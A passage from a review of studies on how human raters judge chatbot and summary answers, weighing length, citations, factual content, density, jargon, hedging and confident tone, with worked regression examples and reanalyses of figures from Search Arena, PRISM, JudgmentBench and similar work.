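For chatbots that search the web, citations are another cue that readers can see without checking any facts. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of regression on about 12,000 votes and found a weight of 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. For questions that needed only a fact, the weight for length was just 0.156. As in PRISM, length seems to have mattered more when the question needed a fuller answer.

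To test whether the quality of citations mattered, the researchers used a language model to compare each claim in about 800 conversations with the web page cited for it. The weight was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so voters seem to have given almost as much credit for an irrelevant citation as for a supporting one. Citations that contradicted their claims had no clear effect.

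This is the clearest sign in these collections that people can vote for a cue even when the quality it is supposed to indicate is missing. A citation adds to the reader's information only if it leads to something relevant, and an irrelevant one could make an unsupported claim look well founded. But Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis shows only correlations. Answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways, for example by making more claims that interested the reader. A claim with an irrelevant citation may also still be true.

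Votes also varied with the type of source cited. Answers that cited technology sites, blogs or social media tended to get more votes, while those that cited Wikipedia tended to get fewer. The researchers read some of the losing answers and found that the cited Wikipedia articles were often long and only loosely related to the question, or out of date for questions about recent events. In those cases, voters may have been responding to the information in the answers.

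Miroyan and colleagues also compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on the ordinary chat site. They turned off citations so that these could not affect the votes. Across all 544 votes, the two versions did about equally well. But on questions that asked for a fact, voters favoured the version with search, by a margin that chance would produce only about once in 80 tries. The researchers attribute this to the precise figures, dates and names in its answers. On requests to edit or process a text, the version without search did slightly better, possibly because it used more lists and headings.

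Votes also vary a good deal from person to person. When three experts judged 100 of the Search Arena comparisons, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Since even experts often disagree with individual voters, a measure of an answer's content is unlikely to predict individual votes almost perfectly.

### Nugget scores against votes

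Nuggets measure content much better than counts of capitalised words do. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested whether voters in Search Arena preferred the answer with more nuggets. They used 5,103 comparisons in which the user asked a single question, and GPT-4.1 generated an average of 12.5 nuggets for each. All nuggets counted towards the score, including those that an answer only partly supported. The researchers treated two answers as tied if their scores differed by 0.07 or less.

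When voters chose the left-hand answer, it also had the higher nugget score in 938 of 1,714 cases (54.7%). When they chose the right-hand answer, it had the higher score in 924 of 1,761 cases (52.5%). Agreement by chance would be below 50%, because in 23% of the comparisons that voters decided, the nugget scores were too close to separate the answers.

In another 817 comparisons, voters chose the answer with the lower nugget score. That is about one in six of all comparisons, and nearly one in four of those where voters picked a winner. Among the 2,679 comparisons with no tie in either votes or nugget scores, voters chose the higher-scoring answer 1,862 times, or 70%.

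That is about the rate at which experts agreed with voters. The comparison slightly favors nuggets, because leaving out close scores removes the hardest cases. Still, GPT-4.1 did no better when the researchers asked it directly which answer was better, agreeing with voters in 68% of the cases where both chose a winner.

Agreement was highest for questions that required a lot of knowledge, at 58.8% for left-hand winners and 55.7% for right-hand winners, with ties allowed. Reversals were most common for ambiguous questions. For example, one visitor typed only "Potatoes" and preferred an answer about cooking methods and varieties, although the other answer, about the history and nutritional value of potatoes, had the higher nugget score. The visitor may have wanted to cook. GPT-4.1 had to infer what the visitor wanted from one word, so the error may be in the nugget score and not in the vote.

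Agreement hardly changed when the nuggets came only from the two answers, without the web pages behind them (54.8% and 52.4%). This may be because voters also usually see only the two answers.

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues interpret their results as support for the idea that people prefer answers with more facts. They acknowledge that other features, such as fluency and how citations are presented, may also affect votes, but they report no control for length. Longer answers tend to contain more nuggets, and Search Arena's voters tended to choose longer answers. The 70% could therefore reflect a preference for facts, a preference for length, or both.

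### Collections with other results

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million pairs of long answers, each with a human preference. They scored the answers in a sample of 5,074 pairs on nine qualities and used the differences in scores within each pair to predict which answer people preferred. The predictions were right 68% of the time.

Coherence had the largest weight, at 0.59, followed by completeness, at 0.41. Conciseness had a weight of 0.17 and factual accuracy only 0.05. Completeness is the closest of the nine features to informativeness, so this is some evidence that people reward informative answers. However, complete answers are usually longer, and length was not among the features, so the weight on completeness may partly reflect a preference for longer answers.

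The low weight on factual accuracy may mean that people don't notice errors, that the two answers were usually about equally accurate, or that the automatic fact-checker was unreliable. The weight for relevance was −0.31, which taken literally means that people prefer less relevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers scored well on relevance but lost anyway. Alternatively, the scores for relevance, coherence and completeness may have overlapped, since they all came from language models responding to similar prompts. When features overlap heavily, a regression can give one a negative weight to offset a large positive weight on another.

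About 70% of the pairs also come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where people rather than AI wrote the answers and other users voted on them. In each of these pairs, the preferred answer is the one that was posted later but ended up with a higher score.

In some collections, length has little or no effect on ratings. HH-RLHF is a dataset of about 170,000 pairs of replies that the AI company Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless chatbots. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) found that the replies people chose were only 2.87 words longer on average than the ones they rejected. In most pairs the two replies were about equally long, so raters had few chances to reward length.

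An average close to zero can also hide opposite preferences. In HH-RLHF, people may have favoured longer replies to ordinary questions and shorter ones to dangerous requests. Consistent with this, length helped predict people's choices even though the average difference was tiny. A model that predicted choices from the text was right 72% of the time, and 75% of the time when Oprea and Bâra also gave it the length of the reply.

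Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference in length or number of unique words between the answers their annotators preferred and those they rejected. But they had limited all answers to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which removed most of the variation in length that could have produced an effect. The finding does show that people comparing two texts do not automatically prefer the longer one.

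### Why regression cannot settle the matter

If a researcher measures the length and the facts of every answer and uses both in a regression to predict ratings, length can get the larger weight even when raters care more about facts. An invented example shows how this can happen.

In a hypothetical study, ratings rise exactly in line with the number of needed facts in an answer, and raters ignore its length. Longer answers do contain more of these facts, with a correlation of 0.8. The researcher can't observe the true number of facts and has to use a measure with a reliability of 0.5, which means that half of the variation in the measure reflects real differences between answers and half is random error.

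The three correlations that the researcher will find follow from this:

- Rating and length: 0.8, because the ratings simply follow the true number of facts.
- Rating and measured facts: √0.5, or 0.707, because of the errors in the measure.
- Measured facts and length: 0.8 × 0.707, or 0.566.

The standard formulas for a regression with two features then give:

weight on length = (0.8 − 0.707 × 0.566) / (1 − 0.566²) = 0.59

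weight on measured facts = (0.707 − 0.8 × 0.566) / (1 − 0.566²) = 0.37

The regression gives length a much larger weight, although the raters ignored it, because length happens to correlate more strongly with the true number of facts (0.8) than the researcher's own measure does (0.707). If the ratings also contained random error, both weights would shrink in proportion and length's would still be larger.

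The result depends on how reliable the measure of facts is.

| Reliability of the fact measure | Weight on length | Weight on measured facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

Length gets its true weight of zero only when the measure is perfect. Even with a reliability of 0.9, which would be excellent for a count of facts, length still appears to matter somewhat. PRISM's count of numbers and capitalised words is probably nearer the bottom of the table. Automatic nugget scores are better, but they agree only moderately with human scores on single questions.

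Collecting more ratings doesn't correct the researcher's estimate for length. With a thousand ratings the estimate might be roughly 0.59, and with a million it will be very close to 0.59, but the correct figure is zero. If the researcher knew how reliable the measure was, a statistical correction could recover the true weights, but such corrections usually assume that the errors are random. A nugget list that systematically omits things a particular reader wants, as in the potato example, violates that assumption.

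The 70% result in Search Arena could also come from voters who always choose the longer answer and never consider the facts. If differences in nugget scores have a correlation of 0.566 with differences in length, as in the example, and both are normally distributed, the answer with the higher nugget score would win about 69% of these voters' votes. Other evidence makes such voters unlikely, such as the preference for the version of Gemini with web search on factual questions.

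### What an adjustment for length removes

Style control avoids the need for a measure of facts, but it can make the opposite error. A researcher with no such measure might suspect that the raters who care only about facts favour long answers, and put length alone into the regression. Because longer answers tended to contain more facts, length would get a weight of 0.8 and explain 64% of the variation in the ratings (the square of 0.8). The researcher would remove this part as style and treat the remaining 36% as the raters' judgement of substance. But all of the variation came from facts, so the adjustment would remove nearly two-thirds of what the raters were rewarding.

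The same thing can happen to a chatbot in a ranking. Suppose model X answers the library question with the first two sentences of C (27 words) and model Y answers with A (20 words). X's seven extra words are "but the registration desk closes at noon", which gives the newcomer good reason to vote for X. If longer answers win more often across the site, style control attributes part of X's advantage to its extra length and gives X less credit for the win. The reduction would be the same if the seven extra words only offered good wishes.

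*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusts LLM judges' scores, with the stated aim of estimating what the preference would be if both answers had the same length. This makes sense for padding, because removing it leaves the information unchanged. But X could only match Y's 20 words by using tighter phrasing or dropping a fact. If it dropped the deadline, both answers would be equally incomplete, and comparing them would no longer show why the newcomer preferred X.

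LMSYS acknowledged this limitation in its post, noting that length may go together with real quality. It gave the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better. It also described plans for randomised trials of length and formatting.

The unadjusted ranking probably places wordy models too high, and the adjusted one probably places thorough models too low. The two rankings differed by only a few places for most of the leading models in 2024. They differed by twelve places for Grok-2-mini, and the votes don't show whether its long answers were padded or complete.

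## Experiments that separate content from length

In an experiment, unlike on a public voting site, researchers can control what each answer contains. They can add facts to a text while keeping its length fixed, or lengthen it without changing its facts. They can also leave the texts unchanged and vary what the raters know about the subject.

### Rating a summary without the article

Liu and colleagues used the third method in 2022, in the study of news summaries that produced their content score. They took 100 articles, with a summary of each by 12 different programs, and asked crowdworkers to score the summaries from 1 to 5. The workers came from a single pool, but they had three different tasks:

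- For the no-article rating, workers saw only the summaries. They had to imagine that each one summarised a longer news story and say how good it was.
- For the coverage rating, workers also had the article, and they judged whether the summary contained all of its important points and nothing else.
- For the similarity rating, workers compared the summary with a reference summary and judged whether the two contained similar information.

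Liu and colleagues then compared each program's average ratings with the average length of its summaries and with its length-normalised content score. This score is the share of the reference facts that the summaries cover, minus a penalty for extra length.

| | No-article rating | Coverage rating | Similarity rating | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with coverage rating | 0.93 | – | −0.25 | −0.09 |
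| Correlation with length | 0.83 | 0.88 | −0.55 | −0.30 |

Workers who had the article and workers who didn't largely agreed on which programs were better, with a correlation of 0.93. This is surprising because someone who hasn't seen the article can't tell what a summary omits or gets wrong, only how well it reads and how much it appears to say. Suppose a stranger to the town scores the four library answers for overall quality, and a librarian scores them for completeness. The librarian should mark A down for omitting the noon deadline. If the two sets of scores closely matched, the librarian would apparently be making little use of their knowledge of the library.

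The coverage ratings also had a correlation of 0.88 with length and −0.09 with the content score. This is not enough to conclude that workers rewarded length and ignored content, because Liu and colleagues had chosen the length penalty so that the content score would not rise with length. A rating that closely tracks length could hardly correlate strongly with such a score.

Without the penalty, the result looks different. Programs that wrote longer summaries also covered more of the reference facts, with a correlation of about 0.76 across the averages that Liu and colleagues report. When two quantities both correlate strongly with a third, they can't be unrelated to each other. If a is the correlation between ratings and length, and b is the correlation between covered facts and length, then the correlation between ratings and covered facts must lie in this range:

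ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.875 (the coverage figure before rounding) and b = 0.76, the range is 0.35 to 0.98. If the 100 articles resembled the larger samples behind the averages, programs that covered more facts must have tended to get higher coverage ratings. The study doesn't show that workers ignored content. Its stronger evidence is that having the article made so little difference.

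Length accounts for much of the agreement between the two groups, but not all of it. The correlation between the two groups' ratings is still about 0.74 after removing the part of each rating that length predicts, so the workers probably had other tastes in common, such as a liking for fluent prose. A further test with a few newer programs also suggests that length wasn't the only influence. Summaries by the language model GPT-3 and by an older program, BART, both averaged 69.5 words. Workers with the article gave GPT-3 the higher score, 3.76 against 3.52, and so did workers without it, 3.72 against 3.58. Yet GPT-3's summaries covered fewer of the reference facts, 27% on average against 37%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-3, because BART had been trained on summaries like the references and had learned which facts their writers tended to pick.

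The results are also much less clear for single summaries than for averages over 100 articles. For single summaries, coverage ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with no-article ratings, 0.55 with length and 0.08 with the content score. Liu and colleagues looked more closely at four workers who had done both tasks for about 20 articles. A worker's coverage scores had a correlation of 0.40 with the same worker's no-article scores, but only 0.19 with other workers' coverage scores. So these workers' general taste in summaries predicted their coverage judgements better than the judgements of other people with the same article did. This may be partly because a person who scores the same text twice may remember the first score.

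Twelve programs are also very few for estimating a correlation. The 95% interval around −0.09 runs from about −0.63 to 0.51, which allows for a moderate relationship in either direction. The 0.93 correlation is estimated more precisely, with an interval of about 0.75 to 0.98.

A more serious limitation is that the content score counted only the facts in one reference summary. The references therefore score perfectly on content by definition, but workers rated them lower than any of the four programs in the further test (2.94 with the article and 2.85 without it). Perhaps the workers didn't value those facts, or perhaps the references, which averaged 55 words and read like bullet points, left out things that readers wanted to know. In the second case, the low correlation between the ratings and the content score would be due to a fault in the references, not in the raters.

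### More facts in the same space

*From Sparse to Dense* used the first method. For each of 100 news articles, four raters saw the article, GPT-4's first summary and four denser rewrites of that summary. The five versions appeared in random order, and each rater picked the best. The table gives each version's average length and number of entities.

| Version | Tokens | Named entities | First-place votes |
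|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 6.4 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 67 | 8.7 | 30.8% |
| 3 | 67 | 9.9 | 23.0% |
| 4 | 69 | 10.8 | 22.5% |
| 5 | 72 | 12.1 | 15.5% |

If the raters had picked at random, each version would have received about 20% of the votes, but the first received far fewer. The researchers had told GPT-4 to include very little information in it and fill the space with stock phrases such as "this article discusses". The second version replaced much of this filler with facts, was five tokens shorter, and won almost four times as many votes. This result, the clearest in the study, is good evidence that people prefer content to padding when they compare the two at about the same length.

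Adding entities after the second version did not increase votes. The fifth version had nearly twice as many entities as the first but half as many votes as the second. The researchers infer that people prefer about 0.15 entities per token, which matches summaries written by people and exceeds the 0.122 of GPT-4's ordinary summaries. They base this on the median vote, which went to the third version, and on the 61% of votes that went to the third, fourth or fifth. However, random votes among the five versions would have produced a median of three and a share of 60%. The most popular version had a density of 0.129, close to that of GPT-4's ordinary summaries, which the raters did not judge. The votes support a weaker conclusion, that very sparse summaries are unpopular and very dense ones are somewhat unpopular.

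It is also unclear why the densest versions lost votes, because two things changed together. GPT-4 presumably added the most important names first, so later additions were less relevant, and it had to compress the sentences to fit them in. Both problems appear in a story about a cyberattack on the French-language television network TV5Monde. The third version added the number of homes the network reaches and the name of a Belgian partner, neither of which matters much to the attack. To save space, it also described the network as being "under a cyberattack confirmed by director Yves Bigot". Raters preferred the second version. In a football story, they preferred the denser version, which added the opposing team and its goalscorers.

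An experiment that fixes length can't distinguish these explanations. Readers might have liked a 90-token summary with all twelve entities, but they weren't offered one. The experiment shows what people prefer when space is limited, but a chatbot can usually add another sentence to its answer.

The four raters also co-authored the paper. They did not know which version was which, but they knew what the study was about, and people who study summaries may tolerate dense prose better than most. Their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.112, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Given the overall vote shares, two raters would pick the same version about 23% of the time by chance, and this kappa means they did so about 32% of the time. One rater gave 43% of first places to the second version and 10% to the fifth, while another liked the fourth version best. Some of this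 disagreement may be noise, but readers with different knowledge and patience would probably also differ about how much detail is enough.

### Why researchers rewrite an answer twice

The remaining method is to lengthen an answer without changing its content. Doing this by hand for hundreds of answers is slow, so researchers usually use a language model. But the model also changes other things. It may correct the spelling, smooth the grammar or make the tone more formal, and a rater may then be responding to those changes.

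Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed a remedy, which is to rewrite the text a second time. In the case of length, the steps are:

1. Take an original answer and ask the model for a longer version.
2. Ask the model to make that longer version short again.
3. Compare the longer version with the re-shortened one, and discard the original.

Both of the remaining texts are now the model's work. If it always corrects spelling, both have correct spelling, and the correction can't explain why a rater prefers one of them. Across many answers, the effect of length is then:

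effect = average of (score of longer version − score of re-shortened version)

Reber and colleagues tested the idea on whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, then scored all the reviews with a reward model. One review with typos scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would wrongly suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly put the effect at zero. Across all the reviews, estimates from single rewrites became less accurate as the researchers added more typos, but estimates from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

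The method assumes that the model's side effects are equally likely in both directions and that they change the score by the same amount whatever the value of the feature under study. This is plausible for spelling. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. The amount of content would then rise and fall with length, and a second rewrite would not cancel the difference. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that no objective test shows whether a rewrite changed only what it should have, and they judged this by reading the results.

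They also used the method on several well-known reward models. Simply comparing long answers with short ones suggested a much larger effect of length than double rewriting did. This result is about reward models, not people, but it suggests that ordinary long answers have attractive features besides their length.

### What people chose after the rewriting

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting with human judges. GPT-4o answered questions, then produced pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of five features: length, structure (such as lists), technical jargon, flattery of the user, or vagueness. The questions used to test length, structure and jargon came from Arena. Three people judged each of the 100 pairs per feature, choosing one answer or calling a tie and giving a short written reason. The majority decided the result.

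For four of the features, the judges were crowdworkers in the United States and Britain who had passed a test for this kind of work. For vagueness, three of the paper's authors judged the answers because most of the questions were about technical details of language-processing research.

| Feature that the rewrite increased | Pairs with a clear majority | Majority chose the version with more of it |
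|---|---|---|
| Structure | 95 | about 90% |
| Flattery | 85 | about 50% |
| Length | 89 | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 91 | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | 98 | roughly 12–20% |

The figure for vagueness is estimated from the averages Bharadwaj and colleagues report across all five features. The figure for structure comes from their remark that people's preference for it equalled the reward models', which was 89.5%.

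The paper's summary figure for human judges is an average correlation of −0.12 between the added features and people's choices. This average is hard to interpret on its own because it combines a feature that people liked (structure) with two that they clearly disliked (jargon and vagueness). The correlation for length was −0.09, which is close to zero.

The simple count for length is more informative. People leaned towards the shorter version. The majority chose the longer one in 30 of 89 pairs, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 44%, so a general preference for longer text is unlikely here. The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs. But individual judges often disagreed with each other. Their reported agreement was 71.9%, on a scale where a two-to-one vote counts as two-thirds and a unanimous vote as one. The lowest possible score is therefore 66.7%, and a score of 71.9%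 means that all three judges agreed on only about 16% of pairs. Three people tossing coins would agree 25% of the time, or less if they sometimes called a tie.

The longer versions may also have contained more than padding. GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer "but change *nothing* else", which seems hard to do. In the paper's example, the short answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds new information by mentioning jogging and cycling, at least 30 minutes a day, resistance training and cortisol. It also uses phrases like "cardiovascular system functionality" and says that people "may" experience the benefits. A judge who disliked it could have been objecting to its length, its clumsy wording or its caution. Nobody counted the facts in the two versions, so the experiment can't show how much information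 the extra words added.

The vagueness test comes closer to varying content at a fixed length. GPT-4o first turned each answer into a broad overview that mentioned many aspects of the subject without explaining any of them. It then rewrote the overview to explain the most relevant aspect in depth, at roughly the same length. The judges overwhelmingly chose the specific version, with 85.7% agreement, the highest for any feature. Like the first step of *From Sparse to Dense*, this indicates that people prefer informative text to empty text of the same length. But the judges in both studies were expert readers who had designed the experiment, so it is unclear whether newcomers to a subject would notice that a confident overview explained nothing.

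### Added words and ordinary length

In PRISM, longer answers tended to get higher ratings, but in the rewriting experiment, people usually chose the shorter text. These results may concern different kinds of length, which would explain why they seem to conflict.

The longer answers in PRISM mostly came from models that wrote more and may have given more information. Comparing them with shorter answers is like comparing library answer C with A, where the extra words include the noon deadline. The rewriting experiment lengthened an existing answer, which is more like comparing B with A. A reader who wanted information and disliked wasted time would choose C over A and A over B. This reader would appear to prefer longer answers in the first comparison and shorter ones in the second, despite applying the same standard to both.

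The results for jargon fit this explanation well. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 ordinary pairs from a collection used to train reward models, treating its labels as human choices. In those pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. A rewrite that added jargon to an otherwise similar answer won only 20.9% of the time. Technical terms in ordinary answers probably tend to accompany expert knowledge, while adding the terms without the knowledge only makes the text harder to read.

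Structure shows the opposite pattern. Structured answers beat unstructured ones 65.5% of the time in ordinary pairs, and more often after rewriting. That makes sense if people value a clear layout for itself, because isolating such a feature in an experiment should make its effect look stronger. The effect should look weaker if people reward the feature only as a sign of something else.

If the explanation is right, length should show the same pattern as jargon, but in this collection it didn't. The correlation between length and preference was weak and about the same in the ordinary pairs as in the rewritten ones. The apparent conflict arises only when the rewrites are compared with other collections, such as PRISM, which had different raters, questions and models.

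Much of the difference between the two studies could also come from the length of the original answers. Those in PRISM were very short. The rewriting experiment began with answers that GPT-4o wrote when instructed to be as helpful as possible, and these were probably much longer and already fairly complete. Lengthening a full answer may annoy people even if the new words contain facts, but they may welcome additions to a very short one even if some are padding.

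*From Sparse to Dense* gives the explanation its best support, because replacing filler with facts won votes while length stayed nearly constant. But it didn't test longer summaries, so it can't show how readers weigh extra facts against extra reading time. The study by Liu and colleagues gives weaker support. Longer summaries did contain more of the reference facts, as the explanation requires, but workers who had never seen the article preferred them nearly as strongly as workers who had. A summary may therefore only have needed to look informative to be preferred.

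### Lawyers and longer documents

A more recent experiment with expert raters fits less well with the idea that people don't reward added length. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks, such as analysing a court order or revising a contract clause. They instructed it to show an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level of depth, precision, completeness, reasoning, judgement and nuance. Practising lawyers compared documents from different levels and preferred the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time.

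The higher-level document was also the longer one in 99.3% of these comparisons, and excellent documents were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers went back to some of the pairs and reversed the difference in length. They kept the excellent document and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one, at the same lower level but with a target of:

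new length = 2 × length of excellent document − length of old weaker document

The new version of the weaker document was longer than the excellent one by about as many words as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 such pairs. They chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

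Yang and colleagues split the original result into a part that goes with length, L, and a part that does not, Q. They assume that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

70.3 = 50 + Q + L

43.7 = 50 + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the excellent documents' advantage over an even split was associated with length. The estimate is imprecise, and the share not associated with length could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

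Claude wrote the new documents from the same source material instead of stretching the old ones. Its instructions gave a word count but didn't rule out adding points, so a 3,000-word analysis of a contract may well cover more clauses than a 1,000-word one, even if its author was aiming for an intermediate standard. If the extra words were padding, experienced lawyers rewarded padding, the opposite of what the crowdworkers did in the rewriting experiment. Yang and colleagues say their figures don't separate a bias towards length from a preference for the useful analysis that longer documents may contain.

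The size of the difference in length hardly mattered in the study's original comparisons. Lawyers chose the higher-level document 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest (337 words or fewer) and 65.7% of the time when it was largest (more than 960 words). If they had been rewarding the extra content, a bigger gap should have produced a stronger preference, unless the additional pages soon stopped being useful. The pattern is easier to explain if lawyers noticed which document was longer and took that as a sign of thoroughness.

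For the second result, lawyers scored the documents one at a time against checklists that legal experts had written for each task. Each checklist contained specific points, much like nuggets, with deductions for errors and irrelevant material. The higher-level document scored better only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Documents from two different levels received the same score on about three-quarters of the individual points. So the longer documents covered barely more of what the experts had listed, but lawyers still preferred them about two-thirds of the time.

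This gap between the checklist results and the lawyers' preferences resembles the one Liu and colleagues found with news summaries, and it has the same two possible explanations. Length and polish may have swayed the lawyers. They may also have valued things the checklists left out, since Claude's instructions for the better documents asked for deeper reasoning and more attention to ambiguity, which a list of expected points measures poorly.

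## Whether raters reward hedging, vagueness or confidence

How sure an answer sounds can also affect its ratings. Most of the evidence suggests that raters tend to mark down refusals, vague answers and admissions of limits, and often favour confident answers, even though a cautious answer is hard to prove wrong. But "hedging" covers several kinds of wording, which give the reader very different amounts of information.

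A chatbot could tell the newcomer about the library's registration desk in any of these ways:

| Kind of wording | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain claim | The desk closes at noon. |
| Calibrated uncertainty | The desk probably closes at noon, but the notice I found is two years old. |
| Caveat | The desk closes at noon, except on holiday weekends, when it doesn't open. |
| Vagueness | The desk keeps shorter hours at weekends. |
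| Admission of limits | I can't look up today's hours. |
| Refusal | I can't help with questions about the library. |

Uncertainty is calibrated when it matches the real chance of being wrong. If a chatbot says it is 80% sure of each of 100 claims, about 80 of them should be true. A rater who values information should like answers that express calibrated uncertainty or mention a real exception, and dislike vague answers and refusals. A rater who values confidence should prefer an unqualified claim to all of these.

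### What people vote for and against

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven collections of ratings for features that matter to raters, without choosing the features in advance. A program found recurring differences between the two answers in each pair, and a language model described each difference in words. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. In the Community Alignment collection, shown in the table, a single model wrote deliberately varied answers to each prompt.

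| Feature of the answer | Collection | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | Arena | −31 |
| Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | HH-RLHF | −14 |
| Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | PRISM | −14 |
| Gives definite opinions instead of staying neutral | PRISM | −8 |
| Says that the answer depends on the person's circumstances | Community Alignment | +1 |
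| Gives a definite, unqualified answer | Reddit | +8 |
| Offers practical steps instead of abstract advice | Community Alignment | +17 |

Refusals did worst, although Movva and colleagues note that Arena's voters often chose toxic content over a refusal. Abstract advice lost to practical steps, as vague rewrites lost to specific ones in the rewriting experiment. But telling readers that the best choice depends on their circumstances, a kind of caveat, made almost no difference. In the PRISM regression, too, refusals and disclaimers lowered ratings, while words of caution hardly affected them.

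The results for confidence are mixed. Reddit users favoured definite replies, but PRISM's participants disliked definite opinions. They also disliked answers in which the chatbot declined to give an opinion, but liked those that dealt with abortion directly and in substance. They may have wanted to hear about a controversy without the chatbot taking a side.

The 14-point penalty in HH-RLHF covers both uncertainty and deflection, so it doesn't show how people rate a useful fact qualified by an honest "probably". The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems. Their results therefore apply mainly to advice and opinion, where it is often unclear how much doubt is justified.

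People dislike some refusals but not others. In HH-RLHF, answers that complied with violent or illegal requests won 14 points less often than the alternative. Oprea and Bâra found that refusal barely distinguished the chosen replies from the rejected ones in the same dataset, possibly because raters favoured refusals of dangerous requests and disliked refusals of ordinary ones, and these preferences largely cancelled out.

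### Admitting limits

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* that people clearly dislike a model admitting its limits. They used GPT-4-Turbo to label the answers in about 5,200 Arena comparisons for properties such as friendliness, clarity and factual errors. They then estimated how much each of 29 properties raised or lowered an answer's chance of winning, with the others held equal. Admitting limits was among the three least-liked properties in nine of eleven groups of questions. The dislike was strongest for unsafe requests and for small talk and value judgements. When GPT-4-Turbo chose between the same answers, admitting limits was among its three least-liked properties in only two groups.

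The labelling instructions define the property as admitting a mistake or a limit on what the assistant can do, for example by saying that it can't access the internet. An answer that said the deadline was probably noon would not qualify, so this result doesn't show that raters dislike hedging. Such admissions often replace the information the person asked for, so raters who vote against them may be choosing the more informative answer.

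An authoritative tone was among the three properties people liked most in answers to exam questions and in functional writing, such as emails and job applications. The definition of this property includes answers that sound authoritative but are not entirely correct.

People also gave errors fairly little weight. If two answers were otherwise equal, a person had a 63% chance of preferring the one with fewer severe errors. The figure was 52% for moderate errors and 49% for minor ones, so people hardly reacted to either. For severe errors, GPT-4-Turbo's figure was 76%, but the comparison favors GPT-4-Turbo because it had also labeled the errors.

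Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, found a similar pattern in 10,000 Arena conversations from mid-2024. An AI labeller decided which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and the researchers compared its choices with people's votes. Their measure runs from −1 to 1:

strength = agreement with votes beyond chance × share of pairs in which the trait differs

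Making more confident statements had a strength of +0.10, close to the +0.11 for being more factually correct. The strength was −0.05 for acknowledging limitations or uncertainty, −0.07 for an avoidant tone and −0.05 for refusing. These small negative numbers can reflect strong reactions to rare events. For example, if one answer refused in a tenth of pairs and the refusing answer lost three-quarters of those pairs, the strength would be −0.5 × 0.1, or −0.05.

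These figures are correlations for one trait at a time. Longer answers also tended to win (+0.16), and confident answers may have been longer. The labeller might also have marked answers as correct because they sounded confident, which would partly explain why the two traits have similar scores.

*The State of HUMAINE*, by the online research recruiter Prolific, draws on 50,769 decisive votes between chatbots from people in Britain and the United States. Prolific's researchers could predict only about 66% of the votes. They suggest that close votes may depend on things their measures missed, such as whether an answer committed to a recommendation or hedged. But when they added a language model's scores for commitment and similar features, made without knowing which answer had won, the predictions became 1.4 points worse. The suggestion may still be right, but this test doesn't support it.

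### An experiment with tone

In a 2023 study, Hosking and colleagues deliberately changed the tone of answers. They began by regressing overall scores on error types in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The regression used Lasso, a method that drops features that add little to the prediction, and it kept six of the ten error types. The other four occurred in fewer than 1% of answers, so their being dropped doesn't mean that people would tolerate them.

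Factual errors may have a much smaller weight than refusals partly because facts are hard to check. Crowdworkers' agreement with one another was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Such disagreement shrinks a regression weight, so people may care about facts somewhat more than the weight suggests.

In the check with mismatched answers, a bad first impression seemed to make crowdworkers find more factual errors and contradictions. Hosking and colleagues suspected that a confident tone might have the opposite effect, creating a good impression that makes statements seem true.

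The researchers gave five models hidden instructions before each request. They told the models to answer authoritatively and persuasively in one version, in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" in another, and in simple or complex language in two more. A baseline version had no instruction about style. Separate groups of crowdworkers gave the 1,500 resulting answers overall scores, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each answer was.

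The cautious answers received the lowest overall scores, and the assertive ones scored slightly above the baseline. Across all the answers, the correlation with overall quality was 0.68 for assertiveness and 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether assertive answers seem better or good answers seem more assertive.

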